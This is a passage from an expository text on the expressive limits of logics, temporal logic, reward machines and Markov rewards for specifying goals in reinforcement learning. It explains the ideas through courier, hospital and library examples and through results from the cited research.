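The number of rounds corresponds to the number of *nested quantifiers* in a sentence. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is a patient" or "for every patient", and it is nested when it lies within the scope of another. "There is a patient such that every other patient recovered" has two nested quantifiers. "At least four patients recovered" has four when written out in full, as "there is a *w*, there is an *x*, there is a *y*, and there is a *z*, all different, who all recovered".

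If a sentence with three nested quantifiers were true in the north ward and false in the south, Spoiler could use it to win. If it begins "there is a patient such that…", Spoiler picks a patient in the north who makes the rest of the sentence true. No patient in the south does, so the rest is false of whomever Duplicator picks there. If it begins "for every patient", Spoiler picks a counterexample in the south, and the rest is true of whomever Duplicator picks in the north. Each round removes one quantifier, so after three rounds only statements about whether picks are the same patient and whether they recovered remain. One of these is true of the picks in one ward and false of those in the other, so Duplicator has lost. But Duplicator can always win three rounds, so there is no such sentence.

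### Counting and reachability

The same argument works for any number of rounds. For *n* rounds, suppose *n* + 1 patients recover and *n* do not in the north ward, with the numbers reversed in the south. Most patients recovered only in the north, but Duplicator wins because each ward has at least *n* patients of each kind. Every first-order sentence has a finite number *n* of nested quantifiers, so it has the same truth value in both wards for that *n* and is wrong about one of them. "Most patients recovered" is therefore not first-order definable.

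"An even number of patients recovered" can't be expressed in first-order logic either. For *n* rounds, the game can be played on a ward of *n* patients and a ward of *n* + 1, all of whom recovered. One ward has an even number of recoveries and the other has an odd number, but Duplicator again has enough patients to answer every pick.

If the doctor knows that no ward will have more than 50 patients, however, she can express both properties by writing out the acceptable numbers for each ward size. The sentence gets longer as the maximum size increases, and no finite sentence covers every size.

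Adding "next door to" to the vocabulary doesn't make reachability expressible, because rooms can be too far apart. Suppose one building has 40 rooms in a single circle and another has 40 rooms in two separate circles of 20. One can walk between any two rooms in the first building, but not in the second. In a three-round game, Spoiler might pick a room in each of the two circles, and Duplicator answers with two rooms on opposite sides of the single circle. Spoiler's one remaining pick isn't enough to show that a path joins one pair and not the other.

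In general, each pick at best halves the gap left for Spoiler, who can therefore check paths of up to about 2ⁿ steps in *n* rounds, so Duplicator can win on large enough circles. This means no formula defines "y is reachable from x by a path of any length", because putting "for every x and every y" in front of it would give a sentence that was true of one circle and false of two. The doctor can still define "reachable in at most ten steps", or any other fixed number, and she can add "reachable from" to the vocabulary as a separate relation.

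Each of these properties can be defined in a richer logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* describes logics that add quantifiers such as "most" and "an even number of" to first-order logic. With a quantifier that means "more than half of everything", the doctor can define "most patients recovered" if the record lists only patients. But she can't use it to define "most of the *A*s are *B*s" in general, which she would need for "most patients over sixty recovered".

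The quantifier "an even number of" is unusual because one more recovery can make a statement using it false, and another can make the statement true again. Väänänen and Westerståhl (2002) note in *On the Expressive Power of Monotone Natural Language Quantifiers over Finite Models* that the quantifier can still be defined from quantifiers that don't switch back and forth in this way.

Reachability is definable in *least fixed-point logic*, which can repeat a step until nothing changes. Starting with one room, each step adds the neighbours of the rooms already in the set, until there are no new rooms to add. The resulting set contains exactly the rooms one can reach. Second-order logic can also define reachability, by quantifying over sets of rooms as well as individual rooms. In a definition based on a formula in ten Cate and Comer, a building is connected if every non-empty set of rooms that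 includes all the neighbours of its members includes every room.

If the vocabulary also puts the patients in order, for example by bed number, least fixed-point logic can define all three properties. Immerman and Vardi proved that on finite ordered structures this logic expresses exactly the properties that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Counting recoveries and following paths can both be done in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't hold without an order, and Hella proved in 1989 that adding any finite number of quantifiers to least fixed-point logic would not restore it.

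Very simple machines can check properties that first-order logic can't express. Suppose a machine reads the ward record as a string, with 1 for each patient who recovered and 0 for each who did not. To check whether the number of recoveries is even, it needs only two states, switching between them at each 1. To check whether most patients recovered, it needs a little memory, such as a stack for cancelling recoveries against failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first-order quantifiers correspond exactly to finite machines that ignore the order of the symbols and never return to a state they have left. So a test suite that counts passes and failures can apply rules that first-order logic can't express, as can a rater whose guidelines are in English, which has the word "most".

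No richer logic can define "harmed" in terms of conditions at discharge. Dora's two situations have identical conditions at discharge, so any rule that depends only on those conditions classifies them the same way, even if the rule can count, follow paths or run an arbitrary computer program. To distinguish them, the doctor needs a feature or relation that differs between them.

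## Goals about the order of events

The final state may not show the order in which events happened, so from here on the outcome is a record of the whole run, listing the events at each step. Suppose an evaluator wants a hospital courier to collect a parcel, then deliver it, and never enter the ward. The evaluator could express this goal with features of steps and the relation "earlier than", but researchers usually use a language made for sequences.

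### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Computer scientists first used it to check that programs behave correctly, following a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. Its main operators are:

- *Next A*: A holds at the next step.
- *A until B*: B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that.
- *Eventually A*: A holds now or at some later step.
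- *Always A*: A holds now and at every later step.

"Until" is enough to define the last two. "Eventually A" means "true until A", and "always A" means "not eventually not A". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from classic control problems. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car up a hill is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up".

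If at most one event happens at each step, the courier's goal is "eventually (collect, and eventually deliver), and always not in the ward".

### A machine that pays rewards

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that pays a reward at each step. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the latest event determine its next state and the payment. A machine for the courier needs four states:

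- *Waiting* is the starting state. If the courier collects the parcel, the machine moves to *carrying* and pays nothing.
- *Carrying* leads to *delivered* when the courier delivers the parcel, and the machine pays 1.
- *Delivered* lasts for the rest of the run unless the courier enters the ward. In that case the machine moves to *spoiled* and pays −1.
- *Spoiled* has no exit. Entering the ward from *waiting* or *carrying* also leads here, with no payment.

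All other events leave the state unchanged and give no reward. The rewards add up to 1 if the record meets the goal and to 0 if it doesn't. Discounting changes these totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit to the ward ten steps after the delivery cancels only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the delivery's reward. If the run has a known end, the machine can avoid this problem by giving the whole reward at the last step.

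The reward for reaching the customer's door depends on whether the courier has already collected the parcel, so it isn't Markov if each step shows only the courier's location. Adding the reward machine's state to each step makes the reward Markov, which lets ordinary learning algorithms work with reward machines. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe this standard construction in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

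### What each language can express about finite records

On finite records, LTL can express exactly what first-order logic can express using "earlier than" and the features of each step. Translating LTL into first-order logic is simple, since "A until B" becomes "there is a step with B, and every step from now until then has A". The reverse translation is much harder and goes back to work by Hans Kamp in 1968.

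Neither language can express "the courier rang the bell an even number of times". The previous section used a game to show this kind of limit for first-order logic, and for LTL there is a direct argument. Take records in which the courier rings at every step. A formula with *n* nested temporal operators has the same truth value on all such records longer than *n* steps:

1. A formula with no temporal operators depends only on the current step, and every step is the same.
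2. "Next A" depends on whether A holds of a record one step shorter, and A has one operator fewer.
3. "A until B" depends on A and B at later steps. As long as many steps remain, A and B don't change from one step to the next, so the only differences come near the end, where all these records are alike.

So the formula gives the same verdict on *n* + 1 rings as on *n* + 2, and one of those numbers is even.

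As with recoveries on a ward, a two-state automaton can check this property. *Monadic second-order logic*, which adds quantifiers over sets of steps to first-order logic, can express it by stating that either the courier never rang or some set of rings contains the first, leaves out the last, and contains exactly one of every two successive rings. Around 1960, Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot independently showed that this logic and finite automata can express the same properties of finite records. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use, have the same expressive power as automata and reward machines.

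A librarian acting as the evaluator might want a record to contain as many returns as loans. No finite automaton can check this for records of every length. If an automaton has 100 states, then among the 101 records that consist of 1 to 101 loans, at least two must leave it in the same state, say those with 20 and 70 loans. If 20 returns are then added to each, the automaton must accept both or reject both, although only the first is balanced. If the library never has more than 50 books out, however, 51 states are enough.

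| Language | Property that it adds |
|---|---|
| LTL, or first-order logic with "earlier than" | The courier collects the parcel and later delivers it |
| Finite automata, or monadic second-order logic | The courier rings an even number of times |
| Automata with an unlimited counter or stack | There are as many returns as loans |

The sum of a reward machine's rewards can act as a counter, but maximising that sum does not always get around this last limit. For example, a machine with one state could give a reward of 1 for each return and −1 for each loan, so balanced records would total 0. If people can also return books they borrowed before the record began, an agent that maximises the total will seek extra returns rather than a balanced record.

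No other finite reward machine can make every balanced record score higher than every unbalanced one. During a long series of returns, the machine must eventually repeat a cycle of states, and each repetition adds the same amount to the total. If that amount is positive or zero, adding one cycle of returns to a balanced record produces an unbalanced record that scores at least as high. If it is negative, removing one cycle produces an unbalanced record that scores higher.

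### Goals with no end date

Records of a run are finite, but many goals concern an endless future. Yang and colleagues use a classification that Zohar Manna and Pnueli published in 1987, which depends on what finite records can establish:

| Goal | Class | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on both of the first two days | Finitary | Yes | Yes |
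| Eventually deliver the parcel | Guarantee | Yes | No |
| Always stay out of the ward | Safety | No | Yes |
| Ring again and again for ever | Recurrence | No | No |
| Eventually stay at the depot for good | Persistence | No | No |

Two further classes combine these. An evaluator always knows after a fixed number of steps whether a finitary goal has been met. The evaluator never knows this for "ring again and again for ever", because any record can continue with a ring every day or with no more rings at all.

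An evaluator who must approve or reject finite records can't express this goal. They could use a deadline instead, such as "ring at least once a week for a year", but that is a different goal. A courier who rings once a month forever would fail it, while one who rings weekly for a year and then stops would pass.

### What an agent can learn from finite experience

Even if the evaluator gives the agent the LTL formula itself, so that the agent knows the goal, the agent still has to learn how its environment works. Yang and colleagues asked when an agent can do this well enough from a finite number of samples.

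Yang and colleagues use a standard called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every finite environment, even though the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, they proved that an LTL goal is learnable if and only if it is finitary.

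In the basic counterexample, a courier stands in a lobby with a green button and a red button. In one building, each press of the green button has a small chance *p* of opening a lift to the customer, and each press of the red button has the same chance of dropping the courier into a basement with no exit. In another building, the buttons' effects are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing. The goal is "eventually reach the customer", and pressing the correct button repeatedly achieves it with probability 1.

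The courier doesn't know which building this is and has *N* practice presses to find out.

1. With probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, none of the practice presses does anything, and the two buildings look identical.
2. Any policy's chances of success in the two buildings add up to 1, because whichever press finally works leads to the customer in one building and to the basement in the other. If ε is less than ½, no policy is good enough in both.
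3. So if nothing has happened, the algorithm fails at least half the time in at least one of the buildings. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − *p*)ᴺ.
4. Keeping this chance below δ requires *N* ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.1, the courier needs at least 16 presses if *p* is 1 in 10, 1,609 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 161,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. No fixed number is enough for every *p*. The same buildings show that "never enter the basement" isn't learnable. The proof extends to every goal that isn't finitary, because a suitable pair of environments can be constructed for each one.

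A deadline removes the difficulty because mistakes in slow buildings then barely reduce the chance of success. If the goal is to reach the customer within ten presses and *p* is 1 in 100,000, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong button lowers the courier's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL goals on this example, with *p* between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. As the theorem predicts, the algorithms needed far more samples at smaller values of *p* to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten.

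The follow-up paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), gives a broader condition for learnability. Roughly, a goal is continuous if two runs that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value, and it is computably continuous if an algorithm can calculate how long is enough. Discounted reward meets this condition because distant rewards hardly count. The goal of eventually reaching the customer doesn't, because however long two runs agree, one may then reach the customer while the other never does.

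### Turning endless goals into rewards

An evaluator can't wait for an endless run to finish, but could give rewards during it. Alur and colleagues ask whether a temporal goal can be translated into rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The translation may use the lists of states and actions, the starting state and the features of each state. It must ensure that every policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the original goal, whatever the transition probabilities are.

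They prove that discounted rewards can't do this for "eventually" or "always", even if each reward depends on the whole history. To see the difficulty, suppose a courier can send a parcel by express or by ferry. Express has an 80% chance of arriving the next day and otherwise loses the parcel. The ferry never loses a parcel, but each day it has only some chance of sailing, and it arrives the same day. "Eventually deliver" favours the ferry, which succeeds with probability 1. If delivery on day *t* earns γᵗ, the expected rewards are:

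| Discount factor γ | Ferry's daily chance of sailing | Ferry | Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Raising γ to 0.99 fixes the choice for the first ferry, but a slower ferry brings the problem back. More complicated rewards don't help, because under any discounted scheme, what happens after some date has almost no effect on the return. A slow enough ferry probably won't sail before that date, so the scheme assigns it almost the same value as a ferry that never sails.

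An evaluator who knew the ferry's chance of sailing could choose a γ close enough to 1 to make the ferry the best policy, but discounted return still wouldn't reproduce the whole ranking of policies. For example, suppose a courier sets off each morning with probability *q* and always delivers after setting off. The courier eventually delivers with probability 1 if *q* is above zero and never delivers if *q* = 0, so "eventually deliver" ranks all the positive values equally and puts zero below them. Discounted return changes continuously with *q*, so if it is the same for every positive value, it is also the same at zero and can't rank zero lower.

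When no chance is involved, LTL can sort policies into only two levels, because a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. A reward machine can distinguish more levels, for example by giving a reward of 2 for the hall, 1 for the porch and 0 for the bin. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals by the policy rankings each can express. It finds that LTL and reward machines can each express rankings that the other can't.

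Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward solves the problem for the simplest goals. For "eventually deliver", Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 at every step before the delivery and 1 at every step afterwards. The average is 1 if the parcel ever arrives, however long that takes, and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of delivery. For "always stay out of the ward", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the courier enters the ward and 0 afterwards.

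"Ring again and again for ever" is harder to translate into rewards, and Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only the events can do it for every environment. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every day within 100 days of the last ring. A courier who is certain to ring every 100,000 days averages 0.001 per day. One who has a 50% chance of ringing daily for ever, and otherwise never rings, averages 0.5 in expectation. The second courier therefore gets more reward, even though the first is more likely to achieve the goal. Adding states to the machine only changes how rare the rings have to be for this to happen, because in a long enough silence any finite machine settles into the same cycle of rewards that it would give if the bell never rang again.

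Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can for every LTL goal. Their machine reads the agent's location and actions as well as the events, and it records every transition so far. Once these transitions include a loop that would satisfy the goal if repeated forever, the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step along that loop. A courier whose round passes the bell only once every 1,000 steps then still averages a reward of 1 per step. If the courier leaves the loop, the rewards stop, although discovering a new transition can restart them.

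This result is compatible with the impossibility proof because the machine depends on the environment's states and actions, though not on its transition probabilities. But remembering transitions can make the machine exponentially large. Le and colleagues show that a machine the size of an automaton for the goal is enough if the evaluator knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are.

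### Learning without a deadline

Translating a goal into average reward doesn't make it PAC-learnable, because a tiny error about the environment can still completely change which policy is best. Goals that use "always" have the same weakness. Suppose a corridor door has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of letting the courier into the ward. The courier then has about a 96% chance of staying out for a year, but no chance of staying out forever. With a perfect door, the chance of staying out forever would be 100%. An evaluator can't rule out the fault after any finite number of uneventful days.

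An agent can still learn such goals in the limit. Le and colleagues do this by solving a series of discounted problems in which the discount factor approaches 1 and the permitted error approaches 0. With probability 1, the policies eventually become optimal for the average reward, and hence for the LTL goal.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for "eventually" goals without using rewards. At stage *k*, the algorithm collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of failure, provided that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. This condition holds from some stage onward. At some later stage, the permitted error falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The chances of failure have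 a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the method extends to all LTL goals, because they can be reduced to "eventually" goals.

These results don't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues. In every environment, the algorithm eventually stops making mistakes, but this can take arbitrarily long, and the agent can't tell whether it has happened. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) finds that the difficulty of learning "again and again" goals depends on structural features of the environment.

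Guarantees after a finite number of samples become possible again if someone supplies the missing fact about the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues note that a lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough for "eventually" goals. In the lobby with two buttons, a courier who knows that *p* is at least 1 in 1,000 can practise on the green button up to 1,609 times, stop if it works, and guess if it never does. This finds the right button with probability at least 90%.

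## Preferences that scores and rewards can and cannot represent

Temporal formulas sort runs into those that meet a goal and those that don't. Scores can put runs on any number of levels and show how far apart the levels are, which matters whenever a policy's results depend on chance. But even an evaluator who reads the complete history of every run and may give it any score can't express every preference over policies.

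### The value of a mixture

The evaluator scores histories. A policy's value is the average score of the histories it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

V(policy) = Σ P(history) × score(history)

Two policies that lead to the same histories with the same probabilities therefore always tie. If a system picks between two policies at random before it starts, taking the first with probability *p*, its value is *p* times the value of the first policy plus (1 − *p*) times the value of the second. This average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the random choice can't be better than both policies.

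In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to judging social choices by their expected score. In a common version of his example, a doctor has one organ to transplant and two patients, Ana and Ben, who would benefit equally from it. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin, because that gives each patient a fair chance. But if outcomes are scored by how much good the organ does, both get the same score, say 1. The toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, exactly as much as choosing Ana outright. Giving the outcomes different scores doesn't help, since the toss would then be worth less than choosing the patient with the higher score.

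One reply is that this describes the outcomes too coarsely. "Ana gets the organ after a toss" and "Ana gets the organ because the doctor picked her" are different histories and can have different scores. If histories with a toss score 2 and histories without one score 1, whoever gets the organ, tossing the coin is the best policy.

With outcome feedback, this works only if the evaluator sees the toss. A program that picks Ana using an internal random number and one that always picks her may both leave the record "Ana gets the organ". Even seeing the toss may not be enough, because a two-headed coin leaves the same record as a fair coin that lands heads. Fairness depends on what else could have happened, and the score for a single run can't reflect that unless the record includes the coin's probabilities.

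If the record can include those, it could also include the entire policy that produced the run. The evaluator could then express any ranking of a finite list of policies by scoring each record according to the policy written in it. With unlimited redescription, the claim that scores can express every preference becomes empty, because no preference could count against it. The theory of expected scores also assumes preferences between all lotteries over histories, and redescription adds impossible ones, such as a lottery in which Ana is certain to get the organ by a fair toss.

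The claim has content only if what counts as an outcome is fixed in advance. For an evaluator, that depends on what it sees. If the records leave out how the doctor or the program chose, no scores can favour the toss, however many runs the evaluator judges.

### Four axioms for expected scores

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences an expected score can represent. Their theorem is about lotteries, which here give histories with fixed probabilities. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for the lottery that leads to lottery A with probability *p* and to lottery C otherwise. The preference must satisfy four axioms:

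- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. This excludes a doctor who can't compare a longer life with a less painful one.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This excludes preferences that go round in a circle.
- *Independence:* A is at least as good as B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is at least as good as *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes the preference for the toss.
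- *Continuity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some *p* the lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is exactly as good as B. This excludes strict priorities, such as refusing any added risk of death for any gain in comfort.

If it is equally good for Ana or Ben to get the organ, independence rules out preferring the toss. Mixing "Ana gets the organ" half and half with itself gives Ana the organ for certain, and mixing "Ben gets the organ" half and half with "Ana gets the organ" gives the toss. By independence, these two mixtures are equally good.

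Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that chance has already decided between C and the other option, A or B, but nobody has seen the result. If the result was C, choosing between A and B makes no difference, and otherwise the choice is just between A and B. This argument assumes that only the final outcome matters, and Diamond's example casts doubt on that assumption.

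The proof of the theorem also shows how to find the scores. The best history scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Every other history's score is the probability of the best history that makes a lottery between the best and the worst exactly as good as that history. Customer A valued the hall at 10, the porch at 9 and a lost parcel at 0, so for this customer the porch is as good as a 90% chance of the hall and a 10% chance of loss. For customer B, who valued the porch at 1, a 10% chance of the hall is enough. Comparisons of lotteries therefore determine the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which comparisons of single outcomes left open. Only the choice of a zero and a unit remains arbitrary. But someone has to ask the customers about lotteries, in addition to having them judge the photographs that come in.

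Some common engineering goals violate the axioms. Suppose a customer wants deliveries to be as fast as possible, provided that the chance of breakage is at most 10%. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity:

- A slow courier who never breaks anything is better than a fast one who breaks 20% of parcels, because only the slow one is acceptable. Now mix each of them half and half with another slow courier who never breaks anything. The mixture with the fast courier breaks 10% of parcels, which is acceptable, and it is quicker on average. The order has reversed, contrary to independence.
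- Suppose two couriers each break exactly 10% of parcels, and one is faster. Mixing the faster one with any chance, however small, of a courier who breaks 20% makes the result unacceptable. No mixture is exactly as good as the slower courier, contrary to continuity.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people's choices often deviate from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when they pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself. Their reply defends the axioms as a standard for goals, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose considered goal is a constraint or a fair toss.

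### From scores to rewards

Reinforcement learning usually spreads the score over the steps of a run. If each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the rewards can represent the same preferences as the score. The evaluator can reward each step with the change it makes to the score of the history. If a delivery raises that score from 3 to 5, its reward is 2. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final score. However, calculating them requires remembering the whole history.

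Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, need a fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Write *t*·A for a step *t* followed by the lottery A, and ~ for "exactly as good as". Each step *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B:

1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·A) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·B) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) A

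When γ(*t*) = 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. Let *t* be a day's wait, A a holiday and B a trip to the dentist. The left side gives an even chance of a holiday after a day's wait or the dentist at once. The right side gives an even chance of the dentist after a day's wait or a holiday at once. Each side has the same chance of a holiday, of the dentist and of a wait, so the axiom requires only that the evaluator not care which of the two is delayed. When γ(*t*) is less than 1, delay makes the holiday less attractive and the dentist less bad, and the uneven probabilities compensate for this.

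Replacing each lottery with its expected score *u* and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))

So a first step can shrink the differences between continuations, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and can never reverse them. Let B be the empty history, with a score of 0, and call the score of the step alone *r*(*t*). The equation becomes *u*(*t*·A) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(A), which is how reinforcement learning calculates a return from a reward and a discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount represent it this way.

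The discount can be the same at every step, or it can vary, such as being 0 at the end of an episode and 1 everywhere else. The evaluator doesn't have to choose it, since it follows from the evaluator's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds both the reward and the discount by sorting single steps and repeated pairs of steps, then searching for break-even probabilities. For example, if a step is worth 4 on its own and 6 when it happens twice in a row, the second occurrence adds 2, half of what the first added, so γ for that step is ½.

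Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed three axioms, each stricter than the one before. The table gives the score for a step *t* followed by a history *h*, except in the last row.

| Axiom, added to the first four | What it requires | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | A shared past never changes which of two futures is better | *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*h*), with *m*(*t*) above 0 |
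| Additivity | The past also never changes how much better one future is than another | *r*(*t*) + *u*(*h*) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

In backgammon, players can double the stakes, which earns nothing at that moment but makes every later gain or loss twice as large. The doubling step has *r* = 0 and *m* = 2. It satisfies memorylessness because it leaves the order of possible futures unchanged, but it violates additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom becomes memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1, and additivity if the discount always equals 1.

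Path-obliviousness suits an evaluator who sees only how a run ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, with diving and figure skating, where judges score the performance. An evaluator with a score φ for every state can reward each step with φ(next state) − φ(current state). These rewards are Markov, and they sum to φ(last state) minus a constant. If there is no discounting and the agent's state contains everything that the evaluator scores, requiring Markov rewards restricts only evaluators who care about how the run reached its end state.

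### Rewarding a single policy

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that Markov rewards can always express the goal of following one particular policy that picks a definite action in every state. The evaluator can give the agent +1 whenever it takes that action and −1 whenever it doesn't. The desired policy then gets the highest possible return.

To reward the right actions, an evaluator has to see the actions and know beforehand which one is right in every state. A customer who sees only photographs, for example, can't reward a courier for ringing the bell.

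This reward also ranks the other policies badly. If two couriers each make one mistake at the same step, they get the same return, even if one forgot to ring the bell and the other threw a parcel into the river. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. An evaluator should therefore also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

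### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which Alice could define a task for Bob:

- *A set of acceptable policies,* all worth more from the starting state than any other policy. In the strict version, they must also tie.
- *An ordering of policies.* This may be partial, so Alice can pick out some excellent policies and some terrible ones and leave the rest open.
- *An ordering of trajectories,* which are histories of a fixed length. Alice could rank reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above reaching a halfway point within twenty.

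They assume a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and deterministic policies. They prove that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho overstate this in an informal restatement, where they say the limit arises in every environment. In an environment with only one state, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

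With two states, one example proves the theorem. Suppose a courier makes a morning round and an evening round every day, whatever else happens, and can take either the bridge or the tunnel on each. For the sake of variety, the customer wants the evening route to differ from the morning route. Let the morning rewards be *m*_B for the bridge and *m*_T for the tunnel, let the evening rewards be *e*_B and *e*_T, and let γ be the discount from one round to the next. Starting in the morning, the four policies have these values, each multiplied by 1 − γ² to keep the formulas short:

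| Morning | Evening | Value × (1 − γ²) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Tunnel | *m*_B + γ*e*_T | Yes |
| Tunnel | Bridge | *m*_T + γ*e*_B | Yes |
| Bridge | Bridge | *m*_B + γ*e*_B | No |
| Tunnel | Tunnel | *m*_T + γ*e*_T | No |

The first two rows add up to *m*_B + *m*_T + γ(*e*_B + *e*_T), and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no Markov reward can express "take different routes". At best, the customer can make all four policies tie, or reward just one of the two acceptable ones.

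A customer who scored whole days could express her preference by giving 1 to any day with two different routes and 0 to any other. Her preference satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth, because which evening route is better depends on the morning's route.

No Markov reward can express the preference in this example under any other discount factor either, even if the actions affect which state comes next. The reason lies in a step of Abel and colleagues' proof for their algorithm. One can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the policy was acceptable at the start, every policy along the way must be acceptable too. Any two optimal policies are connected in the same way, so if a Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, single changes must be able to lead from any member to any other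 without leaving the set. Getting from bridge–tunnel to tunnel–bridge requires passing through a policy that uses the same route twice, which is outside the set.

This test also rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and any two of them differ in every cell.

Some sets of policies pass the test but fail the strict version. Suppose the customer accepts every policy that uses the bridge at least once a day. A reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel puts all three acceptable policies above tunnel–tunnel. But no reward can make the three tie and still leave tunnel–tunnel below them. If bridge–bridge ties with bridge–tunnel, the two evening routes must earn the same reward. If it also ties with tunnel–bridge, the two morning routes must earn the same reward, so all four policies tie.

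Rewards also can't represent Alice's preferences if she accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. This failure is less worrying because no record of what the agent does could distinguish the two policies either. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences because they compare policies by the histories they lead to.

The usual way to represent the preference "take different routes" is to add memory, as a reward machine does, so that each evening's state includes the morning's route.

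### Finding a reward when one exists

Alice can use linear programming, a standard method, to find out whether a Markov reward expresses her task. Each policy takes each action in each state some expected number of times, with later times discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each requirement that one policy be worth more than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

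Abel and colleagues show that, for a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's list. If the rewards can take only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known.

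Alice also has to know the environment. The algorithm can search for a single reward function that works in several environments, but Abel and colleagues prove that one may not exist even when the task is expressible in each environment separately.

They used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Most of their environments had four states and three actions, and they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. They varied six properties, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie, and fewer when the policies differed more.

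The test of single changes explains much of this last effect. With four states and three actions there are 3⁴ = 81 policies. Each differs in a single state from only 8 of the other 80, since a policy can switch to either of two other actions in any of the four states. So if Alice picks two acceptable policies at random, there is at least a 90% chance that no Markov reward expresses her task. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are easy to find, but not how often developers run into them, because random sets of policies are a poor sample of the tasks that people care about.

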